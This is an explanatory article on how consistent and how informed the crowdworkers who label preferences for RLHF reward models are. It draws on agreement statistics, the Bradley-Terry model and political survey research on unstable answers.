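# How consistent and how informed are the crowdworkers who label preferences for reward models?

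## What is a preference label, and who supplies it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on people's judgments of the text it generates. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what makes an answer good. Most people cannot define what makes an explanation clear, but they can usually tell which of two explanations is clearer, and RLHF uses many thousands of such choices to train the model. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three kinds of training now used to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

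A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose, and sometimes how strongly they preferred it, such as "slightly" or "much" better. The person who chooses is the rater. Most raters behind the public datasets are crowdworkers, people who do paid piecework through an online platform or vendor and usually have no expertise in the subject of the responses.

A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to give any response a score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The raters' mistakes and arbitrary choices shape the scores along with their sound judgments. It therefore matters whether a rater would choose the same response if asked again, and whether the rater knew enough to tell which response was better.

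### From a choice to a score

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, raters wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from far more pairs than prompts. In the third and last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. To keep it from producing strange text that happened to score well, the team subtracted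 a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point. No rater corrected the scores during this step, so errors in the reward model directly affected the language model's training.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (for "helpful and harmless") came from live conversations. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and showed them two responses at every turn. The crowdworker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A conversation yielded about four comparisons. Three rounds of collection produced roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

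The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

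The chance of choosing each response depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the gap is 0, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. The chance of choosing the better response is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2.

Training runs the formula backwards. For each label, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the reward model pays a loss of

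$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the average loss small. Suppose that 100 raters label one pair and 73 of them choose response A. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1, each vote for A costs 0.31 and each vote for B costs 1.31, an average of 0.58. A gap of 2 would raise the average to 0.67, because the 27 dissenting votes become so expensive, and a gap of 0 would raise it to 0.69. The loss is lowest where the formula reproduces the actual split of votes.

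Raters therefore need not be unanimous, since the size of the minority determines the size of the reward gap. But a split of 73 to 27 in favor of A can arise in more than one way. Perhaps all 100 raters understood both responses and found them close. Or perhaps 46 knew the subject and all chose A, while the other 54 guessed and split evenly. The reward gap is the same in both cases, which is one reason the formula is trustworthy only if the labels arose under certain conditions.

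Bai and colleagues checked the formula against held-out comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly at rates very close to the probabilities the formula gave, and models trained on a mix of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident. This is evidence that the scores capture what crowdworkers choose, but it doesn't show whether they chose well.

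Much of what a rater could express is never used to train the reward model. Anthropic's interface had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of the course that accompanies his textbook. The instructions told crowdworkers to press a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison at the weakest level of preference and gave all the others equal weight. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped them before training. Comparisons in which raters said they couldn't tell which response was better therefore contributed nothing, and a confident guess counted as much as an informed judgment.

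### The people behind the early datasets

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on each, plus a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The criteria did not include subject knowledge. Scale AI's write-up of a talk about the project says that none of the raters were programmers, although the finished model could do some basic coding.

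Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Seventeen of the 19 held a university degree, though none had a doctorate, and seventeen agreed that the pay was fair. The contractors worked from written instructions that defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could therefore label the same pair differently in the two stages without making a mistake.

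Anthropic selected raters by their writing because Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. They did not filter anyone on label quality. They began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, about 20 of whom produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations, kept the workers whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, and hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check. This select group settled at around 30 people, while a larger pool of MTurk workers mostly worked on provoking harmful responses. The "human preferences" in the helpfulness data therefore come very largely from a few dozen US MTurk workers and Upwork freelancers.

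The researchers tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers earned an hourly rate. MTurk workers earned a fixed sum per task, which the researchers say encouraged quicker conversations. In a typical week, MTurk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the select group's comparisons.

Anthropic's written instructions warned crowdworkers that the model makes up facts, statistics and web addresses, and told them to check specific claims and never to reward a falsehood. The researchers still did not expect much checking, and they saw that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing dead links. Checking a link takes one click and no expertise, so this failure seems to come from a lack of time or effort. A wrong drug dosage would be harder to catch, because a crowdworker without medical training might not think to doubt it.

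The best-documented figures on how long raters spend come from a later, more academic project. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the research platform Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, including a survey and written feedback. Participants who reached the conversations completed about 19 exchanges each with the models, which leaves under four minutes per exchange. In that time they wrote a message, read up to four responses of around 50 words and scored them. Raters can form an impression of a short answer in four minutes, but they can seldom verify it.

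### Generalists and specialists since then

Current practice at the large laboratories is harder to document because they buy labels under contracts that often restrict publication. Lambert estimates that a typical multi-batch contract costs about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private. Very few developers of open models release human preference data and explain how they collected it. Lambert's best examples of such releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

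Vendors sell specialist labour. Surge AI, a labelling company, states in undated marketing material that Anthropic moved to its platform, and advertises "domain expert labelers". It also disparages competitors' data on the same page, so the material is weak evidence of anything beyond what is on offer. Slides for a short course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) list crowdworkers, domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers, and language models as current sources of labels. They describe crowdworkers as fast and cheap, with variable quality and training, and experts as good but expensive and scarce, and suited to specialised tasks. This is consistent with specialists having joined the generalists without displacing them, though the list doesn't show what share of the labels each group supplies.

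The work has also changed. Lambert separates RLHF from a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem or coding task is right. Developers can also create preference pairs automatically by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. Where such a check exists, a rater's ignorance of the subject need not matter. Human labels are still used for questions that no program can settle. Many of these are about tone and taste, but others, such as requests for medical or legal advice, depend on facts that a layperson may not know.

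### Agreement, reliability and validity

Researchers judge labels mainly by agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters choose the same response for the same pair. Repeat agreement, also called test-retest or intra-rater agreement, is how often one rater chooses the same response when shown the pair again.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each label the same 100 pairs, with one response on the left of the screen and the other on the right. They both choose left on 45 pairs and both choose right on 25. On the remaining 30 they differ, half in each direction. Their inter-rater agreement is 70%. Part of that is luck, though. Each of them chose left 60% of the time, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

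$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A month later Ana labels the 100 pairs again and makes the same choice on 80 of them, so her repeat agreement is 80%. Suppose each pair contains one response with a factual error that a specialist could point out, and that Ana chose the response without the error 55 times in the first round. Her labels are fairly reliable, meaning that she mostly repeats her choices, but they have little validity because they hardly measure the accuracy they were meant to measure.

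Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work, and they report that their reward models strongly preferred the worse one. The better answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The worse one explained the Electoral College fluently but gave it 270 members, when it has 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. The researchers point out that the reward models had trained only on machine-written text, so this failure does not prove that crowdworkers would have made the same choice. But a rater who does not know the number has good reason to pick the fluent answer, now and again next month, and so does any other uninformed rater. These raters would usually agree with each other and with their own earlier choices, even though the label was wrong. Collecting more labels from similar people would not average the error away, because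 they would tend to make the same one.

Most public preference datasets do not permit even the simpler check of repeat agreement, which requires the same rater to label the same pair twice and a record of who that rater was. They usually keep one label per pair and drop the rater's identity. Kirk and colleagues list missing rater identities among the gaps in existing datasets, and PRISM attaches a pseudonymous identity to every rating, but its participants rated each response only once, in their own conversations. HH-RLHF's raters did the same, and because their choice of response also steered the conversation, there was no natural point at which to show them a pair again. Measurements of repeat agreement therefore come from separate experiments.

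### What the published figures show

Inter-rater agreement is easier to obtain, and several teams have published it. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same response about 63% of the time, and called this poor compared with similar projects. They suspect that their small sample of about 320 comparisons was unlucky, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. Ouyang and colleagues instead measured how often raters agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group from the same vendors.

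For comparison, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of RLHF, had raters compare summaries, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. The last column of the table converts each rate to kappa, assuming 50% chance agreement, which holds when raters choose either side equally often. The conversion is rough for InstructGPT because its raters could declare ties.

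| Dataset | Who was compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other, training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |
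| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other, one overall choice | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other, safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |

The still earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports lower agreement between its researchers and Scale AI's raters: 38% on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Those raters chose the best of four samples, so these rates should be compared with the 25% that guessing would give.

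These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the workforces, because they depend on the difficulty of the pairs as much as on the skill of the raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports how often the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, agreed with one another. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of the pairs they had talked over. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect of difficulty when they had crowdworkers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so dismissing people for low agreement would have removed some of those who asked the hardest questions.

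InstructGPT's second group of raters had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more than the screened raters did. High agreement therefore doesn't show that screening worked. The second group may have seen easier pairs or shared a simpler rule, such as preferring the longer answer, and the agreement rate is consistent with either explanation.

More recent crowd data has the same ambiguity. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers scored 900 responses from AI assistants, one at a time rather than in pairs. Each worker's scores agreed poorly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3, a language model used as a judge, agreed better with the workers' average, at 0.58. When the researchers read cases where the workers and the model differed, they tended to side with the model, and they suggested that the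 workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time. Those two explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell which is right by measuring agreement between raters.

The rate at which raters agree with each other doesn't show whether they have different preferences or are each inconsistent. Suppose every rater has an 84% chance of choosing response A each time a particular pair appears. Two raters will then agree 73% of the time, close to the InstructGPT figure, and a rater who sees the pair twice will give the same answer 73% of the time. If instead 84% of raters always choose A and 16% always choose B, two raters drawn at random will still agree 73% of the time, but each rater will be perfectly consistent.

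## What does survey research say about people who answer without an opinion?

Political scientists faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, and they were better placed to resolve it because they had asked the same people identical questions several times. Philip Converse of the University of Michigan started the debate with his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which drew on interviews with a sample of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers asked, for example, whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped coins.

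People can change their minds in two years, so this figure alone doesn't show that anyone was guessing. Converse found better evidence in the timing of the changes. If opinions had drifted, a person's answers should have differed more after four years than after two, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. Converse could find only one plausible explanation, which he called the "black and white" model. In this model, some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. He called the random answers non-attitudes.

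Suppose 30 people out of 100 have fixed opinions and the other 70 flip a coin each time they are asked. Half of the coin-flippers will repeat their first answer by luck, so 65 people will look consistent. The 35 who switched must all be guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. The 65 who did not switch include 30 people with opinions and 35 lucky guessers, so their second answer should predict their third fairly well.

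Converse ran this test on the question about housing and power because little had happened in those years to change an informed person's mind about it. The model predicted that the second and third answers would have a correlation of 0.00 among people who had switched and 0.47 among the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fit other questions less closely, and Converse supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds on those. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the public held a real opinion on housing and power.

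The model describes a population and can't identify the individuals who are guessing. In the example, 17 or 18 of the 70 coin-flippers would give the same answer in all three interviews, and nobody could tell them from the people with fixed opinions.

### Were the questions to blame?

The main reply to Converse was that he had blamed the public for the faults of his questionnaire. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a statistical model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to them.

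To see how this could work, suppose that a person's opinion $\theta$ never changes, but that each answer adds an independent error $e$ because the wording can be read in several ways. The correlation between answers in two interviews is then

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

A correlation of 0.3 could therefore come from a public in which nobody ever changes their mind. The errors should partly cancel if researchers average several questions about the same opinion. With $k$ equally good questions, the correlation between the averages rises to

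$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

which is 0.81 for ten questions when $r$ is 0.3.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many survey questions within broad areas such as the economy or moral issues. The averages grew steadily more stable as more questions were included, and could approach the stability of party identification, one of the most stable answers in political surveys. They also predicted presidential votes much better than answers to single questions did. This evidence suggests that most voters have real preferences that any one question measures badly.

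But Converse's coin-flippers would produce the same rise in stability. If 30% of the public hold fixed opinions that put them on the same side of all ten questions, and the other 70% flip a coin for each, the correlation on one question is 0.3. Over ten questions, the coin-flippers' answers mostly cancel out and leave them near the middle, while the people with opinions stay at the ends. The correlation between the averages is again 0.81, although 70% of the public still has no opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that averaging reduces random variation from every source, including variation in the opinions themselves.

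Converse had anticipated the complaint about wording, and found that the standard questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject. When people had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, their answers to the standard question on it were substantially more stable than other people's and began to approach the stability of party loyalty.

### Which people give stable answers?

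Comparing well-informed and badly informed people could show whether vague wording or ignorance causes the instability. Vague wording should affect both groups about equally, whereas ignorance should make the answers of the badly informed much less stable.

For decades the results were mixed. Ansolabehere and colleagues found only a modest gap in the stability of opinions between people who scored high and low on political knowledge. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, a later analysis of survey panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports considerable stability at all levels of political sophistication.

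Freeder and colleagues argued that these researchers had used the wrong measure of knowledge, because a person can know who the chief justice is without knowing which party wants higher taxes on the rich. They used surveys in which people placed themselves, and then the parties or candidates, on a policy scale. A respondent counted as informed about an issue only if they put the two parties or candidates in the correct order in both interviews, which excluded many lucky guesses.

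An American panel answered four questions, on taxes, jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities, in 1972 and again in 1976. Among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between their combined answers in the two years was 0.88. Among people who placed them correctly on none, it was 0.36. Only 8% of respondents were in the first group, and 35% were in the second. Across six comparisons from American and British panels, the correlations averaged 0.82 and 0.34. General political knowledge also made a difference, but a smaller one.

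As the researchers added questions to the scale, stability rose noticeably among informed people but hardly at all among the uninformed. The researchers also examined a 25-question economic scale that Ansolabehere and colleagues had used. On that scale, the correlation was only 0.52 for the fifth of respondents with the least general knowledge, compared with 0.86 for the fifth with the most.

Freeder and colleagues found that the same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew where the parties stood on it. The comparison used respondents who knew the parties' positions on some issues but not on others, to rule out the possibility that informed people are simply more careful survey-takers.

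On most issues, people who knew the parties' positions but disagreed with their own party also gave unstable answers. People who gave stable answers mostly knew their party's view and shared it. They may have adopted that view from the party or chosen the party because of it, and the researchers do not claim to know which. The researchers conclude that about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue.

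This is good evidence that much of the instability lies in people's opinions, but the "knowledge" involved is only knowing which side one's own group takes, which doesn't require understanding health insurance. Broader traits may matter less. In a study of American and Dutch respondents publicised by Michigan State University, education and political interest had no significant effect on stability, while identifying with the left or right did.

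### How people arrive at an answer

Converse's model allows for only two kinds of respondent, stable and unstable. He considered whether the unstable respondents might care about the issue but be torn, and rejected the idea because all of them would have to be torn exactly 50–50. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered a less extreme account, in which most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment.

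If someone has ten considerations about public housing, seven in favor and three against, and answers from one at random, she will support it 70% of the time, and two of her answers will match 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If she instead thinks of three different considerations and follows the majority, she will support it about 82% of the time, and her answers will match about 70% of the time. Her views are the same in both cases, but thinking for longer makes her more consistent. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol) notes that earlier research gave inconsistent support for a link between mixed feelings and unstable answers, and that more recent studies found the link depends on how certain people feel.

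The difference between a guesser and an ambivalent person matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry model treats how often a response is chosen as the strength of the preference for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this survey literature to RLHF in *Position*. They accept that a rater who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on such choices can be defensible. A guesser's choices contain no preference, but a single label from a guesser would look the same as one from an ambivalent rater.

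The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that people often answer survey questions poorly because answering well takes effort. They must work out what the question means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Many people instead give the first answer that seems acceptable, or in extreme cases pick one at random, which Krosnick called satisficing. They do this more when the question is hard, when they have little ability to answer it and when they have little reason to try. All three conditions can hold for a crowdworker who is paid a fixed sum per task to compare two answers about tax law.

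Satisficing differs from having no opinion, since a person may have an opinion but not bother to consult it. Satisficing can still produce stable answers, because someone who always takes the first acceptable option will repeat their choice as long as the options stay in the same order.

People also answer because an interviewer expects them to. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Krosnick's finding that answers shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Such an option doesn't stop everyone without an opinion from taking a side. Many of Converse's respondents answered as if flipping a coin, even though they could say that they had no opinion. Anthropic's eight-point scale did not give raters that option.

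Paul Slovic, another psychologist, argued that people construct many of their preferences while answering a question, from whatever the question makes prominent. His evidence included preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had demonstrated with gambles in 1971. When offered a choice between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, many people chose the likely win. When asked to price each gamble, the same people often put the higher price on the unlikely win, because setting a price draws attention to the money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

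Constructed preferences can pass a test of repeat agreement, because repeating a question makes the same things prominent and people may answer the same way each time. The instability appears when the format or wording changes. InstructGPT's raters ranked responses, PRISM's participants scored them, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose between two. Slovic's work gives reason to doubt that the same person would order the same responses the same way under all three methods. People can also defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

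### A choice repeated within minutes

These researchers mostly studied general policy questions, often asked years apart. Newer experiments are closer to a rater's work. They use forced-choice conjoint questions, in which respondents see two profiles side by side, such as two candidates described by the same list of attributes, and must pick one. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, showed people a pair, then a few similar pairs, then the original again. Across 53 surveys on several online platforms, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer.

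Nothing relevant could have happened in those few minutes, and people apparently did not notice the repetition. None of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with the same design mentioned it. The rate is also similar to one from a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, which asked voters for their vote choice twice, a month apart. Jenke and King calculate that between 11 and 33% of them changed their answer.

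Jenke and King reject both older explanations. They rewrote four questions from a major national survey to remove known faults, such as missing labels and two questions in one, and found no significant change in how stable the answers were. They doubt that respondents lack preferences, because decades of surveys have replicated findings about what people want and deliberate attempts to change people's views usually fail. They attribute a large part of the instability to randomness in human choice, which remains even when people know what they prefer.

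The 23% figure alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It would arise if 46% of respondents answered by coin flip and the rest never changed their answers, or if every respondent picked their favored option about 87% of the time. Jenke and King's stronger evidence is their finding that instability is barely lower among people with a settled knowledge of their own preferences. Their results are compatible with those of Freeder and colleagues, because some randomness may affect everyone's answers and ignorance of the subject may add more.

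### From policy questions to AI responses

Rating AI text should be easier than answering Converse's questions, because both responses are on the screen and the rater doesn't need to have thought about the subject before. If one response ignores the prompt or contradicts itself, most people will notice each time they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many RLHF judgments, particularly those between clearly better and worse responses, probably rest on stable preferences. The political surveys offer some support for this, since even people who did not know the parties' positions gave moderately stable answers about abortion and about busing children to desegregate schools, issues on which people can react without much information.

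However, people who see both options may still change their choice. Nearly a quarter of Jenke and King's respondents, who also compared two concrete profiles, reversed themselves within minutes. Some of those profiles may have been closely matched, as many pairs of AI responses are, because developers often draw both from the same model. Even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about summaries produced that way.

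Questions about values, such as whether a response about a politician is neutral or whether advice to a grieving person is appropriate, are closer to the ones Converse asked. Ghafouri and colleagues, who sort inconsistent ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences and other types, expect the problems from the survey literature to be most common with these questions. They add that raters may disagree because they interpret a word differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating the questions would not reveal this, because each rater could answer consistently.

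The analogy between survey respondents and raters is weakest when the responses cover subjects the raters don't know. Neither answer to a question about public housing is simply wrong, so Converse could only ask whether people had an opinion. When two responses give different doses of a drug, one of them may be wrong, and a rater without medical training can firmly prefer the wrong one.

Such a rater is also less likely to answer at random. Converse thought that the question about housing and power produced such erratic answers partly because its wording gave people no hint of which side would benefit. When people had a hint, such as their own party's position, many gave stable answers without any expertise. AI responses offer many hints, since one is often longer, better organised or more confident than the other. A low-information rater may therefore choose almost at random when two responses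 look alike, but quite consistently when one looks more authoritative. Near-random votes shrink the difference between the two rewards but tend to leave the better response ahead, while consistent votes for the more authoritative-looking response can put the worse one ahead.

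## Do raters choose the same response when they see the pair again?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, examined whether people want chatbots to use stored facts about them. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific and collected recent questions from each person's ChatGPT history. A language model answered each question twice, once with some facts about the person and once without. The participant read the two responses side by side and rated one "much better" or "slightly better", or called them about the same. To test whether these choices were consistent, the researchers had ten participants judge some of their pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

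Raters preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, or 68.0%. Random choices would have matched about half the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when raters had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

Ignorance of the subject probably explains little of this inconsistency. The participants had asked the questions themselves, and the researchers told them to choose the response they would prefer to receive. An expert might have found factual errors, but could not have told them which response they wanted. The two responses in each pair were not nearly identical, either. A language model ranked 100 candidate pairs for each person, and the researchers kept the 15 that differed most in ways traceable to the personal facts.

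The sample is too small to give a precise rate. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied them. For the "slightly better" choices, the interval runs from about 41% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from random choice. Stronger preferences ought to be more stable, but a gap as large as the one between 73.9% and 58.6% would occur by chance about one time in six even if strength made no difference. The researchers still trusted the gap enough to build and test their reward model on only the "much better" choices.

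The 68% may make reversals seem more common than they were, because some participants may have rated a pair about the same the second time. The researchers counted a match only when someone preferred the same response both times, and they do not report how many second answers were ties. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If a similar share of the 75 second answers were ties, or about 14, then participants reversed themselves only ten times and chose the same response in 84% of the other 61 comparisons.

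However, the repeated pairs included more strong preferences than the main dataset. Raters first chose "much better" for 61% of the repeated pairs, compared with 43% of all preferences in the main dataset. With the main dataset's proportions, raters would have chosen the same response again about 65% of the time.

### What a rate of 68% could mean

A repeat rate of 68%, like the 23% reversal rate in Jenke and King's surveys, could come from two very different kinds of rater. The first leans towards one response in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, so her choices match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The second, like Converse's public, always makes the same choice on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, so her choices match with probability $0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68$. All of the first rater's labels contain some information about what she prefers, while the second rater's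 contain none on 64% of the pairs.

Showing each pair a third time would not distinguish the two raters. The first gives three identical answers with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$, and the second with probability $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.25 = 0.52$. These must be equal because, with only two options, at least two of any three answers match, so the rate at which all three match follows from the rate at which answers from two showings match. Converse also had only three answers per person, so his figures could not by themselves rule out that everyone leaned towards one answer but sometimes gave the other.

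If each pair is shown four times, the first rater gives the same answer all four times for 41% of pairs and the second for 44%. A study would need roughly 2,300 pairs to detect that difference reliably. If each pair is shown eight times, the figures are 17% and 36.5%, and a few dozen pairs would be enough. However, a person who saw the same two responses eight times would surely remember them.

The ambiguity also makes it unclear how accurate a reward model could be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices correctly, and describes this as approaching the raters' own consistency of 73.9%. If raters were certain about 48% of those pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could be expected to exceed about 74%, because it would get only half of the random choices right. But if they wavered equally on every pair, they would pick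 their favored response 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted that response would be right equally often. A repeat rate of 73.9% therefore puts the limit somewhere between 74% and 85%, before allowing for the small sample.

These calculations assume that the second choice is independent of the first. A rater may repeat her first choice because she remembers it, which raises the rate. She may also change her mind before the second choice, which lowers the rate even if she didn't guess either time.

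### How often researchers check

Researchers who collect labels for text seldom measure how often raters give the same label when they see an item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers, which held more than 80,000, and found 56 that reported this measure. Many of the others had no human labels to check, as the researchers acknowledge, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 dealt with machine translation.

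The figures in those papers are also hard to compare. Fifteen did not give enough detail to work out how long raters waited before labelling an item again, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. Two studies varied the wait. In one, raters matched the words in a sentence to the words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the wait grew from one week to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale and became less consistent as the wait grew from a few minutes to a few days. Repeating items within one session therefore probably makes labels look more stable than they are.

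Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which crowdworkers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen American crowdworkers from Prolific completed both rounds. They labelled texts as offensive or not, and as positive, negative or objective. They also judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and whether an expression referred to something. Each task had 50 items, all chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

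| Task | Agreement between raters | Repeat agreement | Own inconsistency as a share of disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The raters thus gave a different label about a quarter of the time. An earlier study on hate speech, led by Abercrombie, found almost the same repeat agreement (74.5%) over a similar interval on the same platform.

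With both rates from the same people and items, it is possible to estimate how much raters differ from one another and how much each of them wavers. For a choice between two labels, let $p$ be a rater's chance of choosing the first label and $\bar p$ the average of that chance across raters. Two different raters then disagree with probability

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + 2\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

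The first term on the right is the rate at which raters disagree with themselves, and the second comes from lasting differences between them. An equivalent formula holds for three labels. Across the four tasks, raters disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of items and with each other on 33.3%, so their own inconsistency would account for about 77% of the disagreement between them. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each task.

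This estimate counts a sincere change of mind during the two weeks as inconsistency, and the items were unusually contentious. It can't be applied to AI responses without measuring how often the same raters, on the same pairs, agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Still, it shows that disagreement between raters can come largely from individual raters answering inconsistently, even on questions such as whether a text is offensive, where one might expect lasting differences of opinion.

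The raters were also similarly consistent. The least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of her labels and the most consistent 81.5%. The standard deviation was 4.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 3 when each person repeats 200 items. No one was close to perfectly consistent or to choosing at random, so a few careless workers do not explain the average. But the researchers admitted only people with a 100% approval rate on Prolific, and nearly half of those who started did not finish both rounds, so the less diligent may have dropped out.

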